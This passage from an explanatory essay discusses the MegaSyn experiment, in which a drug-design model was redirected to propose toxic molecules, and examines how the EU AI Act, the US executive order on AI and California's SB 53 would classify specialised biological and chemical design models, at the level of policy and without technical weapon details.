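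*Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), an article from King's College London, points out that nobody made any of the molecules. The 40,000 are therefore predictions, and many may be wrong. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational methods for finding cancer drugs, concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect a program of this kind, not that the molecules are toxic. That seems right, and the ease of redirection is worrying on its own.

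Urbina and colleagues did not think their program was exceptional, since similar software was freely available. They were also concerned that many companies make molecules to order with, in their view, hardly any checks to stop them from making new toxic ones. They recommended controlling access to published models through an online interface, setting up a hotline for reporting misuse, and teaching science and computing students about the problem. They censored the paper themselves, and the journal's editor and reviewers then removed more details. Ekins later wondered whether he and his colleagues should have published it at all.

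A critic, von Csefalvay (2022), agrees in *A different shade of grey* that reversing the scoring is easy and says everyone in the field already knew this. But he thinks virtually all the proposed molecules are probably useless in practice, because a good score doesn't mean that someone can make and use the substance. He also doubts that regulation would stop a determined state and fears it would obstruct research.

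His point about the molecules is a good reason not to be too impressed by the number 40,000. His argument against regulation is weaker. Rules that won't stop an expert may still stop most other people. Urbina and colleagues were worried about companies that fill orders without checking them, and a government could regulate those companies without regulating anyone's software.

### The same program with a different goal

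MegaSyn is an optimiser that works in a single domain, so Legg and Hutter's equation would give it a very low score. It has no model of other minds and is even less able than ELIZA to converse with a Turing test judge.

Reversing the scoring made the program dangerous without making it more or less intelligent. The Turing test could not have detected the change, since both versions would fail it the same way, but a chemist could have spotted it at once by looking at the scoring rule.

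The program also depends on people for everything except the design, since they have to choose the goal and make the molecule. MegaSyn is therefore dangerous mainly because of how people might use it, unlike the imaginary paperclip machine.

### Design models since 2022

The tools have multiplied in the several years since the experiment. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Developers released almost as many of them in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. The surveyors examined 57 of the most advanced tools in detail. Of those they classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source, so anyone could download and modify them.

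Epoch AI, in *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, finds that around half of the models in its database design proteins or small molecules. A smaller group predicts the properties of viruses and other pathogens, which helps with vaccines but could also help an attacker. According to *BioFirewall* (2026), protein-design models now produce working proteins with shapes not found in nature. Developers have also begun to connect design programs to automated laboratories, but so far mostly in rehearsals without real experiments.

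Chemists are making molecules easier to build as well as to design. The chemist Martin Burke has described a modular way to join carbon-based building blocks, and his laboratory has set up an international task force on safeguards, according to the Beckman Institute's *Publication in Science charts a path to democratized molecular innovation* (2026).

Melissa Hopkins, a health security specialist at Johns Hopkins University, writes in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (2025) that chatbots might help more people attempt a biological attack, by explaining things that would otherwise take training to learn. The concern about specialised biological models is that they could make the worst attacks more harmful. *ABC-Bench* (2026) describes language-model agents that already operate biological software, so a chatbot could give a specialised model the conversational ability it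 lacks.

Researchers who assess these tools look mainly at what people could do with them. *BioTIER* (2026) describes an index by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND, two policy research organisations. The index rates a tool by its capabilities, its potential for misuse, how easily people can get it, and how mature the technology is, but not by whether it can converse.

Another method is to divide an attack into steps and ask which of them a tool makes easier. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, apply this method to ESM3, a model that designs proteins and predicts their structure and function. They use seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the weapon, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier.

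A made-up calculation shows why this might matter. Suppose an attacker must complete seven independent steps and has a 50% chance at each. His chance of completing all seven is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%. If a tool raises his chance at four of the steps to 60%, his overall chance doubles to about 1.6% (0.5³ × 0.6⁴), even though none of the steps has become easy. But if he has almost no chance at one of the other steps, such as getting hold of materials, his overall chance stays close to zero however much the tool helps.

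Qureshi and colleagues admit that their ratings are subjective and that no measurements support them. They also report the opposing view, from *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), that current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real risk. Nobody has settled this disagreement, but legislators can still ask whether the law covers such tools.

### The European definition, element by element

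The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies only to things that meet its definitions. Its definition of an AI system, in Article 3(1), closely follows one that the OECD revised in 2023. The main difference is that the Act includes autonomy and adaptiveness in the definition itself, while the OECD notes in a separate sentence that systems vary in both.

The European Commission published draft guidelines on the definition on 6 February 2025 (Regulation Tomorrow, *European Commission issues guidelines on AI system definition in EU AI Act*, 2025) and adopted the formal version that July. Its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition into seven elements. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The table applies the elements to MegaSyn.

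| Element | What it requires | MegaSyn |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | The system runs on computers | Yes |
| Autonomy | It has some independence from human control | Yes, since nobody specified the 40,000 molecules one by one |
| Adaptiveness | It may go on learning while in use, but need not | Makes no difference |
| Objectives | It has explicit or implicit goals | Yes, in its scoring rule |
| Inference | It works out how to produce outputs, using AI techniques such as machine learning | Yes, since it learned from data about molecules |
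| Outputs | It produces things such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Yes, both designs and predictions |
| Influence | Its outputs can affect physical or virtual environments | Yes, since a chemist could make the molecules |

MegaSyn therefore appears to be an AI system in European law, whichever way its scoring is set. The guidelines support this by giving drug discovery as an example of AI that learns from unlabelled data. None of the seven elements mentions language, conversation or an understanding of people, and none requires general ability, so the Act uses "AI" to name a kind of technology rather than an achievement.

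The inference requirement excludes most ordinary software. The Act does not cover programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people, such as a spreadsheet or a database that finds last month's customers. ELIZA would probably fall outside the Act, since Weizenbaum wrote its rules by hand.

Deep Blue is harder to classify and could plausibly fall on either side of the definition. The guidelines' examples of systems that may fall outside it include a chess program that looks ahead by fixed rules and evaluates positions without having learned from data. But the guidelines also include search and optimisation methods among the techniques that make something AI. AlphaZero is much more clearly an AI system, because it learned to play.

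The guidelines also exclude some optimisers. A system that uses machine learning only to speed up an established method of calculation, such as a physical simulation, may not count as an AI system. So Dmytry's program for improving aeroplane wings might not be an AI system under European law, while MegaSyn is one. The classification depends on how the programs work, and depends little on how well they perform or how much harm they could do.

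According to the European Commission, the vast majority of systems that meet the definition face no requirements under the Act. The Act bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of manipulation, and sets requirements for systems in listed high-risk areas, such as recruitment and medical devices. Molecule design is not one of those areas. The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and this exemption might cover a company's own search for medicines.

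A chatbot, by contrast, must be designed to inform users that they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. European law therefore adds a requirement for systems that converse, but a system does not have to converse to count as AI.

### General-purpose models and the language criterion

The AI Act has a separate category, the general-purpose AI model, for models that people can build into many different products. Article 3(63) requires such a model to display "significant generality" and to be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. This category is closer to the general intelligence that researchers try to define, though the Act doesn't require human-level ability.

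"Significant generality" is hard to check, so the Commission proposed an easier criterion in July 2025. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it meets two conditions:

- its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, which engineers use to measure computing effort); and
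- it can generate language, as text or audio, or can generate images or video from text.

The Commission explains that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. Turing chose conversation for his test for much the same reason. But the Commission treats language only as an indicator that a model is general-purpose. A model that meets both conditions doesn't qualify if it can do little except transcribe speech, and one that doesn't meet them can "exceptionally" qualify if it is general enough.

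MegaSyn's training almost certainly took fewer than 10²³ operations, the threshold for computing effort. A fast server performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need more than three years to reach it. Whether MegaSyn meets the language condition is slightly less clear, because many programs of this type write each molecule as a string of letters and symbols. These strings are literally text, but nobody could use them to explain or discuss anything. This uncertainty hardly matters, because MegaSyn does one narrow job. The Commission's own examples exclude a chess-playing model and a model of physical systems for that reason, even if their training took 10²⁴ operations.

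ESM3, which comes in three sizes, is a harder case. A user gives it partial information about a protein, and it fills in the rest. Hopkins suggests that the largest version already meets the language condition because it reads and writes amino acid sequences much as ChatGPT reads and writes sentences. This argument is not very convincing. The Commission chose language because models can use it to communicate and reason, and a protein sequence isn't a means of communication. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the guidelines mean human language.

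She argues more convincingly that ESM3 could qualify under the exception for unusually general models, since it can carry out many different tasks with proteins. The Act doesn't specify whether generality within one science is enough. One of its non-binding explanatory passages, called recitals, treats a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and large-scale training as signs of generality. Even the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. But another recital gives text, images, audio and video as typical outputs, which suggests that the legislators had broader models in mind.

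The computing threshold also raises a problem. Qureshi and colleagues say that the smallest ESM3, which anyone can download, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, ten times the threshold, but Hopkins gives that figure for the largest. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations by multiplying a model's parameters by the number of pieces of data in its training and then by six. For the smallest ESM3, with 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion pieces that Qureshi and colleagues report, the result is about 6.5 × 10²¹, roughly a fifteenth of the threshold, so Hopkins is probably right. If so, counting protein sequences as language would bring in the largest ESM3, which people can use only through the company's filtered service, and leave out the free one.

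### Hazard without generality

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", whose developers must assess and reduce dangers such as the model helping someone make weapons. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, and the criteria mention biological sequences, but the model must already be general-purpose.

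A hazardous model that produces no language therefore normally falls outside the class. The Commission could still include it as an exception if it can do many different things, but the Act provides no way to include a model that does one thing extremely well, however dangerous the model is. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present.

They suggest that the Commission could designate ESM3 by reading "generality" more broadly, or rewrite the guidelines so that generality within a science counts. Neither remedy would help with a narrow program like MegaSyn. They also suggest amending the Act so that the Commission could designate a model as a systemic risk without first finding that it is general-purpose. This would address the problem directly, but legislation is slow. Another of their suggestions, export controls on biological models, would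 do nothing about misuse inside the EU.

### American thresholds

Urbina's team briefed the White House science office on the experiment, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. President Biden's executive order on AI followed in October 2023 and required developers to report models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* notes that the order set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. That threshold was 10²³ operations.

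This rule depended on a model's training data, not on whether the model could talk. The largest ESM3 model would have comfortably exceeded the lower threshold. The rule would not have covered MegaSyn, because drug-like molecules are not biological sequences and its training was almost certainly too small. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines artificial intelligence much as the OECD does, so MegaSyn would meet that definition. But the law's duties concern "frontier models", which must be trained on a broad range of data, designed for general output, and trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. Training the largest ESM3 model took about a hundredth as many operations, and SB 53 has no lower threshold for biological models.

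SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk to include expert-level help with making a chemical or biological weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Urbina and colleagues worried about this danger, but the law addresses it only when it comes from a very large general model. California's law has no language requirement, but it leaves out the same specialised programs as the EU's.

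### Regulating by type or by hazard

Rules based on the type of system are easier to apply, because a developer can estimate computing effort before training begins and can easily tell whether a model will generate text. The European Commission wanted conditions that are "simple to check", because many companies have to apply them. It admits that computing effort is an imperfect measure of what a model can do.

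Rules based on dangerous capabilities would be closer to what legislators are worried about, but harder to apply, because someone has to decide what counts as dangerous and then test for it. A deeper problem is that the same capability makes MegaSyn both dangerous and useful. It can find poisons because it can predict toxicity, and a company that couldn't predict toxicity would give patients worse medicines. Banning this capability would be absurd, but restricting who can use the most capable versions, or recording what people ask for, would be more reasonable.

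The law can also regulate what people intend. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner has it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine, in a suitable type and quantity. The rule applies even to molecules nobody has thought of yet. It would cover anyone who used MegaSyn's designs to make a poison for killing people, whether or not MegaSyn is AI. But a rule about intentions does little about a developer who innocently publishes a program that others misuse.

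Checks can also be made before a design becomes a substance. *BioFirewall* describes a recommendation by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, to screen users' requests to biological design tools and the tools' outputs, and to attach a signed record to each design. Companies that make DNA to order can also check the orders. But researchers found in 2025 that open-source design models could produce variants of dangerous proteins that screening software missed. They then worked with four companies to improve detection.

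Computing effort and type of output could still serve as a simple first filter, provided that legislators don't use the same filter for every purpose. Whether a model generates language is a sensible test for deciding which developers must write documentation for the thousands of businesses that build on their models, but a poor one for deciding which must check whether their models could help someone make weapons. A lower computing threshold for models trained on biological or chemical data, followed by an assessment of capability and access like the RAND index, would be much better at identifying dangerous models. It would still miss some small programs. MegaSyn ran on one company's server, so the check on a firm that makes molecules to order may be the only one that would ever apply to its designs.
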